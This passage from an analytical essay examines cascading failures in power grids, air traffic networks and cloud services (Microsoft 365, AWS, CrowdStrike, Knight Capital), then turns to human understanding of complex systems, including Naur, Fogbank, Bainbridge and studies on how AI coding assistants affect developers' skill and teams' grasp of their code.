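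### Complexity, age and neglect

The network behind the ground stop had run for decades, and it failed while a contractor was replacing part of it, so its age doesn't explain the timing. Officials have mostly described the ground stop as a problem of age. The old equipment clearly had little spare capacity, and newer equipment might have handled the extra load.

A half-finished replacement can be more complex than either the old system or the new one. During the work, engineers have to understand both networks and the devices that connect them, and any old part may have to work with a new one that its designers never knew about. Chris Sununu, who heads the trade group Airlines for America, compared the job to getting an iPhone to talk to a flip phone and expected more trouble before it was finished. If he is right, finishing the replacement would remove much of the added complexity. Delaying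 the work would keep the old equipment in service longer, with fewer people each year who know how to repair it.

Neglect contributed to all three failures, but not equally. In Ohio, trimming the trees would probably have prevented the failure. Closer supervision might have prevented the FAA's, and Duffy admitted to senators that the agency had not supervised L3Harris as well as it should have. It is harder to name one neglected duty that would have prevented the blackout in Spain. Faster rule-making and better performance from the conventional plants would have helped, but the panel's long list of contributing factors suggests that several things had to change.

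The three cases also differ in how much time people had to respond. FirstEnergy's operators had about an hour after the first line failed, but lost most of it because their alarms were silent. Red Eléctrica's operators had half an hour from the first swings, but less than half a minute once large plants began to disconnect. Air traffic controllers could stop the danger from growing by keeping aircraft on the ground. About 3,500 were already flying, and all landed safely because some radio frequencies and radar feeds still worked. The groundings disrupted more than 18,000 flights and 1.5 million passengers over three days. A power grid has no equivalent of a ground stop, because supply and demand have to match at every moment.

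### How service came back

Most power stations need electricity to start, so operators cannot simply switch a grid back on after a total blackout. During the 2003 blackout, part of western New York kept its power, supplied largely by hydroelectric plants at Niagara Falls and on the St Lawrence River, and operators in New York and Ontario rebuilt their grids outwards from it. Quebec also kept its power. It exchanges electricity with its neighbours mainly through direct-current links, which do not spread disturbances the way ordinary lines do.

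Spain and Portugal also had outside help. The connection to France had not kept the Spanish grid from collapsing, but it shortened the blackout. The first line from France was live again by 12:44, eleven minutes after the collapse, and a link from Morocco followed at 13:04. Hydroelectric plants that can start without outside power restored supply to other separate areas, which operators then joined together. Portugal's transmission grid was back shortly after midnight and Spain's at about four in the morning.

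During the ground stop, L3Harris had to find two sites among thousands before it could block them. Duffy said better monitoring would have made this quicker. The people who kept the failure from becoming dangerous were mostly outside the network. They were pilots, who can try other frequencies when they lose contact, and controllers at the centres that still had a signal. Bedford arranged a call with the heads of the airlines within about half an hour and briefed them several more times that evening.

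## Failures in software and cloud services

Cloud companies usually investigate their own failures, so their accounts are less independent than the accounts of the blackouts, but the better ones explain in some detail how the failure happened.

### The Microsoft 365 outage of November 2026

On 12 November 2026, the day before the US ground stop, millions of people lost access to Microsoft 365, a package of email and office software. The outage hit Exchange Online, the email service, hardest. It lasted 23 hours and 50 minutes, from 16:20 UTC that day to 16:10 the next, according to 365Fanatic's *Microsoft 365 outage 12 November 2026*. Redmond (2026), in *The Great Exchange Online Outage of November 2026*, calls it the biggest outage Exchange Online has ever had. Redmond's own email came back sooner, after nearly 18 hours.

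The company released its final account, Microsoft's *Post Incident Report* (2026), on 20 November. It traces the outage to a latent defect in the version of Windows that ran on the gateway servers, the machines that users' connections pass through on the way to their mailboxes. Information Age's *Microsoft says months-old bug caused global outage* (2026) gives further details from a preliminary report. Together they describe this sequence:

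1. In July, Microsoft changed the software on the gateways to fix an earlier problem. The change spread worldwide over several weeks and ran for more than three months without trouble.
2. The day before the outage, nearly 14% of the gateways' capacity went out of service, which had no effect on its own.
3. About 15 hours before the outage, the chat and meeting service Teams had a problem, and its traffic moved automatically to the gateways that Exchange Online used. A few servers in some regions began to fail.
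4. On 12 November, North American traffic reached its daily peak and more servers stopped responding.
5. Microsoft's traffic system sent their users to healthy servers, which then failed as well. In under two hours, more than 80% of the gateway servers were unresponsive.

Microsoft blamed the missing capacity on "an unrelated issue" in its preliminary report and on planned maintenance in its final report. The difference matters a little, because engineers can sometimes postpone maintenance or cut it short when other traffic arrives.

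The defect caused lock contention. A lock lets only one task at a time use a shared resource, and contention is the queue that forms when many tasks want it at once. In an invented example, each processor core needs the lock for 2% of its working time. On a machine with 16 cores, the lock is busy 32% of the time, and tasks rarely wait long. On a machine with 64 cores, demand is 128% of the time available, so the queue grows until the machine does nothing but wait. This difference shows why Microsoft's load tests missed the defect. *Microsoft blames its Microsoft 365 outage on a dormant July bug* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the tests concentrated on weaker hardware with fewer cores, where the contention was milder.

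### How the load grew

If a share *x* of the servers is out and the others take over all the traffic, the load on each remaining server is multiplied by 1/(1 − *x*). This increase in load brought down the ten servers in the earlier example.

| Capacity out of service | Load on each remaining server | Highest normal load that healthy servers could survive |
|---|---|---|
| 14% | 1.16 times normal | 86% of capacity |
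| 50% | 2 times normal | 50% of capacity |
| 80% | 5 times normal | 20% of capacity |

A rise of 16% is modest, and Microsoft says that without the defect, the gateways would have handled all three conditions together. But the effects of lost capacity and extra traffic multiply. If Teams had added 20% to the traffic, for example, each remaining server would have carried about 1.4 times its normal load.

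By the time 80% of the servers were down, the rest faced five times their normal load. That would have overloaded even servers without the defect, unless they normally ran below a fifth of their capacity. So the defect was needed to start the cascade, but probably not to continue it.

Two features of the system's design made the outage worldwide. Microsoft had divided the gateways into separate units to stop trouble in one region from spreading to the next, but the divisions failed because of what the preliminary report called "a separate issue". Microsoft also has two independent, differently built gateway systems. Teams could switch between them, which is how its traffic came to be on the Exchange gateways, where it added to the load on Exchange Online. Exchange Online could not switch, and Office Watch's *Microsoft 365 outage* (2026) quotes the company's explanation that this was "for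 scale reasons".

The failure also reached services people might not think of as email. According to a summary of the final report relayed in Slashdot's *Microsoft Admits Some Emails Bounced During Global Outlook Outage, Reveals New Failures* (2026), a tool that removes malicious messages after delivery ran late because it could not get current threat information. Some users who clicked on a protected link may have seen an option to skip the safety check. Microsoft found no permanently lost business email, but some messages to long-inactive consumer mailboxes expired and went back to their senders.

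### Why rollback and automatic recovery did not help

Rollback, or returning to the previous version, works when the trouble follows soon after the change. A faulty configuration caused the failure of Microsoft's cloud platform Azure on 29 October 2025. CRN's *Microsoft’s Eight-Hour Azure Outage* reports that Microsoft began restoring the "last known good" configuration at 17:40 UTC and declared the outage over shortly after midnight.

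The update behind the November 2026 failure dated from July, so there was no recent change to undo. It had passed every stage of its release because the conditions that triggered the fault did not arise during those weeks. Charles Lamanna, the Microsoft executive responsible, explained in a statement quoted by Constantin that by the time they did, the normal tools could not quickly reverse the update. Engineers had to write a new one that restored the affected code's earlier behaviour.

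They took about three hours to establish that the high load came from missing servers rather than extra traffic. By 22:00 UTC they had restarted many servers and tried to bypass the faulty components, without success.

Restarting the servers failed because users' programs were still waiting to connect, and the accumulated traffic stopped each server again as it came back. The automatic recovery system was not designed for so many failures at once. Engineers began to install the corrected software at 07:20 UTC on 13 November, fifteen hours after the outage began. By then it was the middle of the night in the United States, and the peak in traffic that had helped to set off the outage was long past. Metastable failures typically continue in this way after their trigger has gone, although in this case the defect was also still in place. Engineers brought servers back in batches, first in Asia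 and the Pacific and then in Europe.

Recovery tools can have latent defects too. TechRadar's *Here's why your Microsoft Office stopped working this week* describes an earlier outage in which a fault in Microsoft's release system sent an untested update to every group of machines at once, instead of starting with a test group. The same fault had corrupted the records that automatic rollback relied on, so engineers had to reverse the update by hand.

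### Whether accumulated complexity was the cause

The November outage meets the condition about combination fairly well. The gateways had handled dozens of weekday peaks with the defect in place, so heavy traffic alone had not been enough to cause the outage, and the missing capacity had no effect until the load rose. The damage would also have been much smaller if the divisions between regions had not failed, which a simpler description of the outage, as a defect that made servers fail under heavy load, leaves out.

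It also meets the condition about accumulation, because the July fix, the rule for moving Teams traffic and Exchange Online's dependence on one gateway each existed for its own reason.

The case is weakest on foresight. Engineers could have known that a load test should include the machines that carry the load without predicting the exact combination. The isolated failures after Teams moved, which began up to 15 hours before the collapse, were also a warning. Microsoft's engineers may have been unable to tell them from the ordinary failures of a very large service, but the only account of what they saw comes from the company, which has an interest in reassuring customers. Better testing might well have prevented this outage, but it would not have changed the arrangement that let one defect stop email almost everywhere.

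### Recovery that spreads the failure

In the Microsoft outage, server failures harmed the remaining servers by increasing their load. In AT&T's long-distance telephone network on 15 January 1990, the recovery of one switch disrupted others, and their recovery caused further disruption.

An AT&T switch in New York detected a minor fault, signalled neighbouring switches to stop sending it calls, and reset itself within seconds. When it began passing on calls again, the first call to reach each neighbour caused that neighbour to record that the switch was back. If a second call arrived within about a hundredth of a second, while the neighbour was still updating its records, a software defect damaged the neighbour's data and it reset too. When it came back, its own calls triggered the same failure in other switches. AT&T had introduced the defect a month earlier in an update meant to speed up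 recovery.

All 114 switches ran the same program, and a defect in it made every switch vulnerable. The failure was a cascade because a switch crashed only when a neighbour's messages arrived at the wrong moment. Spare switches running the same program would have crashed too. Roughly half of the calls on the network failed for about nine hours, until engineers reduced the flow of messages enough for the switches to stabilise.

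A milder version occurred on 25 January 2023. TechRadar's *This is what caused the recent huge Microsoft 365 and Teams outage* reports that during a planned change to one router's address, a Microsoft engineer entered a command that made the router send messages to all the others on the company's wide-area network. They all recalculated their routes, and customers had slow or broken connections for more than five and a half hours. In both networks, a message that was harmless between two machines did great damage when every machine had to act on it.

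### A race between automated processes

Amazon Web Services, the largest cloud provider, had a long outage in its Virginia region on 19 and 20 October 2025. It began in DynamoDB, a database that many of Amazon's other services depend on. Programs find DynamoDB by looking up its address in a directory, which Amazon updated automatically. One program wrote plans listing the current addresses. Three copies of a second program applied the plans, each working independently so that updates would continue if one failed.

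Amazon's account of the failure describes a race condition, the same type of defect that silenced FirstEnergy's alarms in 2003:

1. One copy checked that its plan was newer than the one in force, and then fell far behind in applying it.
2. A second copy applied a much newer plan and began to delete old ones.
3. The slow copy finally applied its plan, overwriting the newer one. Its check was by then out of date.
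4. The second copy deleted that plan because it was old, which left the directory with no address for DynamoDB at all.

The automation could not repair the empty entry, so engineers restored it by hand after about two and a half hours. The outage continued for more than eleven hours after that. The system that manages Amazon's rented computers had lost contact with many of its machines while DynamoDB was down, and it now tried to reconnect to all of them at once. The attempts timed out and went back into the queue. Engineers had to limit the incoming work and restart parts of the system.

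Each program's action was sensible on its own, but the order of the actions caused the harm. A single copy would have avoided the race, so redundancy added an interaction here, as Perrow warned. However, a single copy might well have been less safe overall. A better remedy is to make each copy check again at the moment it writes.

### Old code that came back to life

Knight Capital, a large American stock trader, lost more than $460 million in about 45 minutes on 1 August 2012. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) investigated, so the case is better documented than most software failures.

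The trouble began in 2003, when Knight stopped using a trading function called Power Peg but left its code on the servers. In 2005 programmers moved the code that detected when Power Peg had bought or sold enough, and nobody retested the function because it was no longer in use. In 2012 they wrote a new function and reused Power Peg's old activation signal for it. A technician then installed the new code on only seven of the eight servers that sent out orders.

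When the market opened, the signal reached the eighth server and started Power Peg, which had no way to detect when it should stop. While processing 212 customer orders, Knight's system made about four million trades. Staff suspected the new code and removed it from the seven servers where it was working properly. The rollback made things worse because it started the old code on those servers too.

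The Knight failure meets the condition about accumulation more clearly than the other cases, since each step has a date and its own motive. It was hardly a cascade, though, because one server did the original damage without making any other fail. Knight was also careless, since it had no rule that a second person should check an installation, and the SEC found that Knight's system had sent staff 97 emails mentioning the error before trading began. The case is good evidence that unused code can be dangerous, but it only weakly supports the idea that complexity makes failures spread.

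### CrowdStrike and the common cause

The outage of 19 July 2024 was mostly not a cascading failure, though it is often the first example people give of one in software. CrowdStrike, an American security company, sent a small data file to computers running Falcon, its software for detecting attacks. The file caused Falcon to read a 21st item from a list that held only 20. Falcon runs in the core of Windows, where such an error crashes the whole computer, and Microsoft estimated that 8.5 million machines went down.

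The mismatch had been in the software for months without causing harm because no earlier file had used the 21st item. Like Microsoft's defect, it was latent. A Microsoft gateway failed when its neighbours' traffic arrived, so protecting half of the gateways from overload would have helped the other half. A computer running Falcon, however, crashed when it received the file, regardless of what happened to other computers, so saving four million of the machines would not have kept the remaining four and a half million from crashing.

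This was therefore a common-cause failure, although it led to cascades in some of the organisations that depended on the machines. Delta Air Lines cancelled about 7,000 flights over five days, partly because its crew-assignment system could not catch up with the backlog. Other airlines recovered sooner.

Complexity explains rather little of the first stage. A much simpler product would have done the same damage if it had run in the core of Windows on as many machines and received a faulty file everywhere at once. Concentration mattered more, because thousands of organisations had bought the same product. So did a form of tight coupling between the supplier and each customer, because the supplier could change all of their computers within minutes, which left no time to notice the fault. CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes, which was too late for most customers.

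CrowdStrike released new versions of its software in stages but sent data files of this kind to everyone at once, because protection against a new attack is more useful the sooner it arrives. Sending the file to 1% of the machines first would have limited the crash to about 85,000 machines, provided that somebody was monitoring them, but the delay would also have given attackers more time. Repair was slow because most of the affected machines crashed each time they started, before they could download a correction, so staff had to fix them individually. At fifteen minutes each, repairing 8.5 million machines would take more than two million hours.

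For premise 2, then, the CrowdStrike outage is evidence about coupling, but hardly any about complexity. Counting it as a cascade would make the premise look better supported than it is and would point to the wrong remedy, such as spare computers that also ran Falcon.

### Whether large outages are becoming more common

This section includes these five failures because they are well known and illustrate different mechanisms, so they cannot be used to measure a trend, even though three of them happened between July 2024 and November 2026.

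Lists of recent incidents are not much better. CRN's *Microsoft 365 Nine-Hour-Plus Outage* describes several Microsoft failures in January 2026. One was a fault in the Copilot assistant that took 42 minutes to resolve after Microsoft acknowledged it. Another was a power interruption that affected services in Washington state for seven and a half hours. Microsoft blamed another failure on a different company's network. The month could be counted as having one outage or four, depending on how long a failure must last, how many people it must affect, and whether failures caused by other companies are included.

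Even the length of a single outage depends on how it is defined. Suped's *microsoft 365 outage disrupts exchange online mail flow* dates another failure from 31 August to 3 September 2026, a total of 67 hours. But email was flowing again by 1 September, and availability was above 99% on 2 September. Ranking outages by official duration would put this one far above the November outage, which did much more harm.

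Uptime, the share of time that a service works, avoids some of these problems because nobody has to decide what counts as an outage. *Microsoft 365 Quarterly Uptime Number Sinks to New Low* reports uptime of 99.526% for the first quarter of 2026, the lowest Microsoft has published. That is equivalent to about ten hours without service over 90 days. The figure is evidence of a decline, but it covers one provider and averages all regions and products, so a single bad incident can account for most of the decline.

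By contrast, an annual survey of data centre operators by the Uptime Institute, which certifies data centres, shows outages becoming less common. In 2020, 78% of operators reported an outage in the previous three years, and by 2024 the share had fallen to 53%. But power failures, the leading cause of the serious outages they report, could easily become rarer while software failures become more common. Firms have also moved work from their own buildings to the large cloud providers, and many more people notice an outage at one of these providers than at a single operator.

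Amazon publishes reports on only its largest failures, and Huang and colleagues counted 15 over a decade, or about three every two years. Even if that rate stayed constant, a given two-year period would have an 8% chance of containing six or more, so an apparent doubling would be weak evidence that failures had become more frequent.

Outages probably seem to be multiplying partly because they are more visible. Public trackers such as Downdetector rely on users' complaints, which increase with the number of users even if the service is no less reliable. But growth in users also makes each failure worse. If a service with 100 million users is down for two hours a year, and later has 400 million users and is down for one, its downtime has halved but the hours its users lose have doubled, from 200 million to 400 million. Nobody can say with confidence from the available counts that large cloud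 outages have become more frequent. It is safer to say that they now affect more people at once, which is due to concentration as much as to complexity.

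## Human understanding as a limit

Premise 3 holds that human understanding limits how well people can prevent cascading failures and repair the damage. "Understanding" can mean several abilities here, and people often have some of them without the others:

- predicting what a system will do;
- explaining why it did something;
- changing it without breaking it;
- restoring it after a failure.

L3Harris restored the US air traffic network in November 2026 by blocking two sites, although the parties still disagree about why the traffic on it multiplied. Even an engineer who can explain every component of Chua's circuit cannot predict its voltages far ahead. Knight Capital's staff tried to restore their trading system before they could explain the fault, so they removed the working code.

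Whether a system can stop safely largely determines which of these abilities people need to keep it safe. If it can, they need to notice trouble and know how to stop the system, and they can look for the explanation later. A power grid cannot pause, so engineers have to predict failures and build defences in advance. These predictions can be rough. For example, a service that runs below a third of its capacity and allows at most two retries will recover from a passing overload, whatever caused it.

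Every system that people keep altering needs people who can change it safely. AT&T's network collapse in 1990 and the Microsoft outage of 2026 both came from updates meant to fix or improve something. Being able to explain a system's behavior matters mainly because it helps people change and repair the system. After restarting the servers failed, Microsoft's engineers had to find the defect before they could write a correction.

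### Naur's view of what a program is

The computer scientist Peter Naur thought that the ability to change a program safely exists only in people's heads. In *Programming as Theory Building* (1985), he argued that the main product of programming is the programmers' knowledge of how the program deals with its part of the world, and that the code and documents are secondary. He called this knowledge a theory in the philosopher Gilbert Ryle's sense, meaning that someone who has it can do a thing and also explain it, justify it and answer questions about it.

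Naur's main example is a good compiler that group A wrote and group B wanted to extend slightly for a different machine. Group A gave group B the annotated code, full documentation and personal advice. In several major cases, group B proposed additions that ignored what the design could already do, though the documentation discussed it at length. Group A saw the problem instantly each time and suggested something simpler. Other programmers later took over group B's compiler without group A's help. After about ten years the original structure was still visible, but their additions had made it useless.

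The other example is a factory-monitoring system of about 200,000 lines of code. The producer's fault-finders had worked on it for years and could not think of any further document that would help them. Programmers at the customers' sites had the documentation and training, but regularly got stuck on problems that the fault-finders solved easily.

In Naur's terms, a program dies when the team that holds its theory breaks up. It may keep running and producing useful results, and people notice its death only when somebody asks for a change that nobody can make intelligently. This offers one explanation for Lehman's law that a program grows more complex as people change it. Programmers can usually make a change in many ways that work, but only people who know the theory can tell which ways fit the design.

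The evidence is thin. Both cases come from Naur's own experience or from people who told him about theirs, and neither includes a comparison. Naur also claimed that rebuilding a theory from documents alone is "strictly impossible", which is more than the cases support. He expected that people would rarely have to try, and advised new teams to rewrite the program from scratch instead.

### The lost recipe for Fogbank

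The US government had to try something similar with a classified material code-named Fogbank, which is used in the W76, a nuclear warhead for submarines. The government made Fogbank in the 1980s and needed more from 2000, when it began to refurbish the warheads. By then the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the agency in charge, had few records of the process, and almost all the experts had retired or left, according to *Nuclear Weapons* (2009), a report by GAO, the auditors of the US Congress. The production plant was gone too, and only a small pilot plant remained.

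The NNSA knew this was one of the programme's biggest risks. It considered a substitute that was cheaper and easier to make, but dropped the idea, partly because it was confident it could repeat what it had done before. In March 2007 the final batches of new Fogbank turned out to have problems. An emergency effort called "Code Blue" did not solve them in time, and the first refurbished warhead was a year late. GAO put the extra cost at $69 million, with $22 million spent on the production problems, $23 million on developing a substitute after all, and $24 million on keeping the assembly plant in Texas on standby, which included keeping its technicians in practice.

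Investigators eventually traced the trouble to an impurity. The original purification had left some of it in the material, and a later step depended on it. The new plant purified the material more thoroughly, which made the Fogbank worse. Nobody in the 1980s had documented, tested or controlled the impurity, so the original staff had evidently made Fogbank without being able to explain fully why their process worked. They might have helped the new team copy the old process exactly, but they might not have been able to say which changes were safe.

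The new team succeeded, and ended up with a better explanation than the original makers had. A Los Alamos article quoted in The War Zone's *Fogbank Is Mysterious Material Used In Nukes* describes how the team reconstructed the process from historical records. They also had the pilot plant and years of experiments, so the case does not contradict Naur's claim about documents alone. But it suggests that people can recover lost know-how if they have enough time and money. The $69 million was a little over 2% of what the NNSA then expected the whole W76 programme to cost.

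Poor planning added to the delay caused by lost knowledge. The NNSA had allowed two years to relearn the process in a new plant, but the plant opened about a year late. GAO notes that the warheads were delayed by almost exactly the same amount, and blames poor risk management. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation argued that bad planning mattered at least as much as the missing workforce. But the programme needed those two years only because the knowledge had been lost. Fogbank is good evidence that lost understanding makes repair slow. The Navy could keep its old warheads in service during the year's delay, but a city could not wait that long for its electricity to be restored.

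### The hardest tasks with the least practice

People can also lose know-how while staying in the same job. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) examines operators in process industries, such as chemical manufacturing, after computers had taken over most of the control. Designers had automated the tasks they could specify and left operators the rest, mostly watching the automation and taking over when it failed.

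Taking over from automation requires skills that fade without use. A formerly expert operator who has spent years watching a screen may overcorrect and send the process swinging around its target. The operator also needs a feel for what the plant is doing at that moment. Bainbridge noted that operators who controlled a plant by hand might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to develop this feel. When automation fails suddenly, the operator has to act without that preparation.

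Suppose a plant with five crews has one serious fault a month. If the crews handle every fault, each crew handles two or three a year. If automation then deals with 19 out of 20 faults, each crew handles one about every eight years, and it will be a kind that the designers could not build the automation to handle.

Monitoring an automated system is no easier. Experiments have found that even highly motivated people cannot keep their attention for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. An alarm can help, but then somebody has to notice when the alarm fails, and FirstEnergy's operators did not notice in 2003. Good automation can also hide a growing fault by compensating for it until it no longer can. And if a computer makes the decisions because people cannot make them well enough, a person who has to check those decisions as they happen has what Bainbridge called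 "an impossible task".

Bainbridge suggests that operators control the plant by hand for a short period in every shift, or train on a simulator. No simulator can reproduce a fault that nobody has thought of, so training for extreme situations has to teach general strategies rather than set responses. A plant that can fail within seconds needs a reliable automatic response. If engineers cannot provide one and the consequences of failure would be unacceptable, they should not build the plant. Bainbridge's last irony is that the most successful automation may require the most spending on training, because its operators get the least practice.

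Automation can still prevent more failures than operators' loss of practice causes, since the most automated generation of airliners has the lowest rate of fatal accidents. Bainbridge's point is about the failures that automation does not prevent. Those matter most for premise 3, because a cascade is usually a failure that the automatic defences have already failed to stop.

### Whether divided knowledge is enough

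The obvious objection to premise 3 is that nobody has ever understood a whole power grid or operating system, yet most of them work well most of the time. The Linux kernel works, for example, though no one can have read all 43 million lines of it. If a programmer can read 200 lines of unfamiliar code an hour, reading the kernel would take 215,000 hours, or more than a century of full-time work. Reading only the lines that developers added in version 7.1 would take nearly two years. The rate of 200 lines an hour is an assumption, and the real one varies a great deal with the code and the reader.

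Engineers manage this by dividing the knowledge so that each person understands one part and its interfaces with other parts. A programmer, for example, can save a file without knowing how the disk stores it. Tests catch many mistakes that nobody could have found by reasoning, and recovery procedures such as restarting a server or returning to an earlier version often work even when nobody knows the cause of the failure. If these methods have been enough for systems of 43 million lines, they may be enough for much larger ones, provided there are enough people to share the work. On this view, premise 3 sets a standard that no complex system has met or needed to meet.

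Cascades cross the boundaries along which people have divided their knowledge of a system. The description of an interface usually covers normal use, but seldom what a part does to its neighbours when it is late, overloaded or restarting. In Ohio in 2003, the computer staff, the operators and a neighbouring utility each knew part of what was wrong, but nobody put the parts together until it was nearly too late. Similarly, retries can overload a server even when the client's and the server's programmers each follow a sensible rule.

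Testing and recovery procedures can partly substitute for understanding a whole system, but they can also fail at the boundaries between its parts. Teams that test their parts separately will miss faults that occur only when those parts interact, and a recovery procedure may work only if everything around the broken part still works. Microsoft's automatic recovery could handle a few failed servers, but not the failure of most of them at once.

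This reply also has limits. Its cases are well known because the failures spread, and nobody writes reports on the far more numerous faults that stopped at an interface. The missing knowledge was often small. In Ohio, one phone call between the computer staff and the operators might have supplied it. The reply therefore does not require anyone to understand the whole system, only that somebody knows how each part's failure affects the others.

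The amount of such knowledge depends on interactions rather than size. If a company has 40 teams and each relies on three others, they have to track 120 dependencies. If each relies on ten others, the same 40 teams have to track 400. Premise 3 is therefore strongest for preventing cascades in systems with many interactions. It is weaker for limiting the damage, because a circuit breaker can work without anyone knowing what caused the fault.

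### Cognitive debt

When knowledge of a system is divided among several people, it is enough only while they keep it up to date. *From Technical Debt to Cognitive and Intent Debt* (Storey, 2026) describes how a software team can lose this knowledge without anyone leaving. In its example, a team of students was building a product quickly with AI, and in the eighth week simple changes began to break things in unexpected places. The students blamed messy code, but it turned out that none of them could explain why they had made certain design decisions or how the parts were supposed to fit together.

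Storey uses the term "cognitive debt" for the gradual loss of a team's shared understanding of its system. Unlike technical debt, it is in the people rather than the code, so a team can have tidy code and still not know how it works. A third kind, "intent debt", builds up when nobody records what the system is for and why it is built as it is. AI may reduce technical debt by cleaning up code and writing tests, but add to cognitive and intent debt.

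The mechanism is close to Naur's. Programmers have to form some idea of how code works in order to write it, even badly, but they can accept code from an AI without forming one. Using a tool for a limited task, such as checking spelling, does little harm. The harm comes when people accept a tool's output with hardly any scrutiny, which the researchers Shaw and Nave call "cognitive surrender". Storey cites their finding that it makes people more confident even when the AI is wrong, so a team may not notice how much understanding of its code it has lost.

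Storey agrees that developers have always worked with partial knowledge, but argues that the gap in their understanding can now grow faster and is harder to see. Signs of cognitive debt include developers who are afraid to change the system, changes with unexpected results, and newcomers who cannot get up to speed. Badly written code can also cause all of these, so cognitive debt is difficult to measure separately. *Cognitive Debt in the GenAI Era* (2026), a study of practitioners' discussions, calls the concept "emerging and loosely defined". The student team is a single case, and many student projects stalled in the eighth week before AI coding tools existed.

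*Perceived Differences in Activity and Experience* (2026), a survey of developers, gives the idea some support. Developers reported that when they used AI, they more often lost track of what their code was supposed to do and less often stepped through it with a debugger. But they reported practically no change in how much they found and fixed bugs, so any loss of understanding had not yet visibly affected that part of their work.

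Storey's remedies take time away from producing code. One is for developers to explain to each other code they did not write. Another is to have an AI rebuild a feature in a different way so that the team can learn from comparing the two versions. *Cognitive Tours* (Storey, 2026) presents a prototype that leads people through a system's design decisions, code and tests. AI helps find outdated steps, but people decide what matters and write the explanation.

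### The January 2026 experiment

The best-known experiment on the subject tested individuals rather than teams. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, a study from the AI company Anthropic, Shen and Tamkin (2026) recruited 52 developers who used Python regularly but had never used Trio, a library for writing programs that do several things at once. More than half had been coding for at least seven years. They had up to 35 minutes to complete two small tasks with Trio. Half, chosen at random, could use a chat assistant based on OpenAI's GPT-4o that saw their code and could write a full solution on request. The others had only the instructions and web search. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

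The AI group averaged about 50% on the quiz and the other group 67%, according to Anthropic's summary. The paper also gives the gap as 4.15 points out of 27, or about 15 percentage points. Either way, the gap is large, at roughly three quarters of a standard deviation. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner on average, but that difference could easily be due to chance.

The gap was widest on questions about debugging. The typical developer without AI ran into three errors during the tasks, against one for the typical AI user, and Shen and Tamkin suspect that fixing those errors was how people learned. They also watched screen recordings and sorted most of the AI users by how they had used the assistant:

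| Use of the assistant | People | Average time | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asked it to write all the code | 4 | 19.5 min | 39% |
| Began with questions, then handed over the coding | 4 | 22 min | 35% |
| Had it find and fix errors repeatedly | 4 | 31 min | 24% |
| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 22 min | 65% |
| Asked for code together with explanations | 3 | 24 min | 68% |
| Had it write the code, then asked questions to understand it | 2 | 24 min | 86% |

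The twelve people in the last three rows averaged about 69%, slightly more than the group without AI, so using AI did not always mean learning less. But the groups are tiny, and these people chose their own way of working, so they may have been the ones who would have learned the most anyway.

An hour-long experiment with a new library can show that people may finish a task without learning what it would normally teach them, but not what happens over years of maintenance. Developers who maintain a system repeatedly work with the same code, discuss it with colleagues and get called when it fails, which could close the gap. The gap could also widen if they hand all of that work to AI as well. The participants had little reason to learn Trio, since they would probably never need it again. Shen and Tamkin expect a larger effect from agents, which edit code directly and require less human involvement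 than a chat assistant.

*(Im)Paired Programming* (Balepur, Baumler and colleagues, 2026) tested an agent in a setting a little closer to maintenance. In the study, 54 computer science students built a variant of tic-tac-toe as a web page. Some used an agent that edited their code, while the others had a chatbot that gave only short, generic snippets. The agent's users did the first task better and faster, but scored much lower on questions about their own code. All the students then had to extend their programs with only the chatbot's help. The agent's users did not do much better, although they had started from more accurate code. Among students whose first versions were equally accurate, those who had used the agent did worse.

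Experiments have had mixed results. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026), a review, describes a trial with 211 people in which access to an assistant raised participants' later unassisted scores by about a quarter of a standard deviation. Most of the gain lasted at least a week. As in the Trio experiment, the people who asked for explanations did best. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) followed 10,419 users of a programming contest site from 2018 to 2025. Users who showed signs of using AI in place of practice tended to improve more slowly, but this was not the case among those on the rosters for elite competitions. The study was observational, and it too measured individual skill rather than a team's knowledge of a shared system.

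### A team's review budget

A team can maintain its understanding of code it didn't write by reading that code. Suppose eight people each spend five hours a week reading, for a total of 40 hours. At the assumed rate of 200 lines an hour, they can read 8,000 lines a week. If the team produces 6,000 lines a week, reading them takes 30 of the 40 hours.

Suppose AI triples a team's output from 6,000 to 18,000 lines of code a week. At 200 lines an hour, the team would need 90 hours to read it all. In 40 hours it can read 8,000 lines, or 44%. The other 10,000 go unread each week, which adds up to 480,000 lines after 48 weeks.

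The percentage of new code a team can review does not depend on how fast it reads, as long as AI's code is no harder to read. If reviewing used to fill a share *u* of the time set aside for it, and output grows *g* times, the team can read a share 1/(*gu*) of the new code, up to all of it. Here *u* is three quarters and *g* is three, so the team can read about 44%. With the same growth, a team that had been using all of its review time could read a third of the new code, and one that had been using only a third of its time could still read everything.

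These figures understate the loss. Previously, each line of code had an author who knew it and a colleague who had read it. If AI writes the code, no one knows the lines that reviewers skip.

Still, a team could choose to spend more than five hours reading. Each person would need eleven and a quarter hours a week to read everything, which a team that spends less time writing code could probably find. But in *Why Johnny Can't Vibe* (2026), a survey of 116 people, only 25% said they thoroughly read every line of AI-generated code before running it. Those who read more carefully reported accepting code with hidden bugs less often, though they also tended to be more experienced.

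Teams could also read selectively. If only a fifth of the 18,000 lines could do serious damage, reading those would take 18 hours, well within the time available, and machine-checked proofs might cover some of them. But it is hard to know which fifth to read. Knight Capital's programmers had good reason to ignore Power Peg, which nobody had used for nine years, until a new function started it.

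## Whether AI makes software more complex

Premise 4 is that AI adds complexity and change to engineered systems faster than it adds understanding of them. AI is producing a lot of code. In its filing to sell shares to the public in October 2026, Anthropic credited its AI model, Claude, with about 90% of its code, according to LeMagIT's *90 % du code de Claude est désormais écrit par Claude* (2026). 金融界's *Anthropic披露，2026年9月其代码库超90%贡献内容由Claude编写* (2026) reports from an amended version of the filing that Claude wrote over 90% of code contributions in September, and that each engineer contributed more than 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter as in 2024.

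Anthropic sells Claude, so it has good reason to use it heavily and to advertise that use, and other companies probably see smaller increases. Spotify's engineers merged more than twice as many changes each month with AI, according to InfoQ's *Spotify More Than Doubled Monthly Code Changes as AI Accelerated Development* (2026).

The amount of code written doesn't show how much of it is still in use a month later, or how much consists of tests and one-off experiments. An engineer who rewrites a 1,000-line file five times has contributed 5,000 lines without making the program longer. Studies of the programs themselves provide better evidence.

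### Projects before and after they adopted AI

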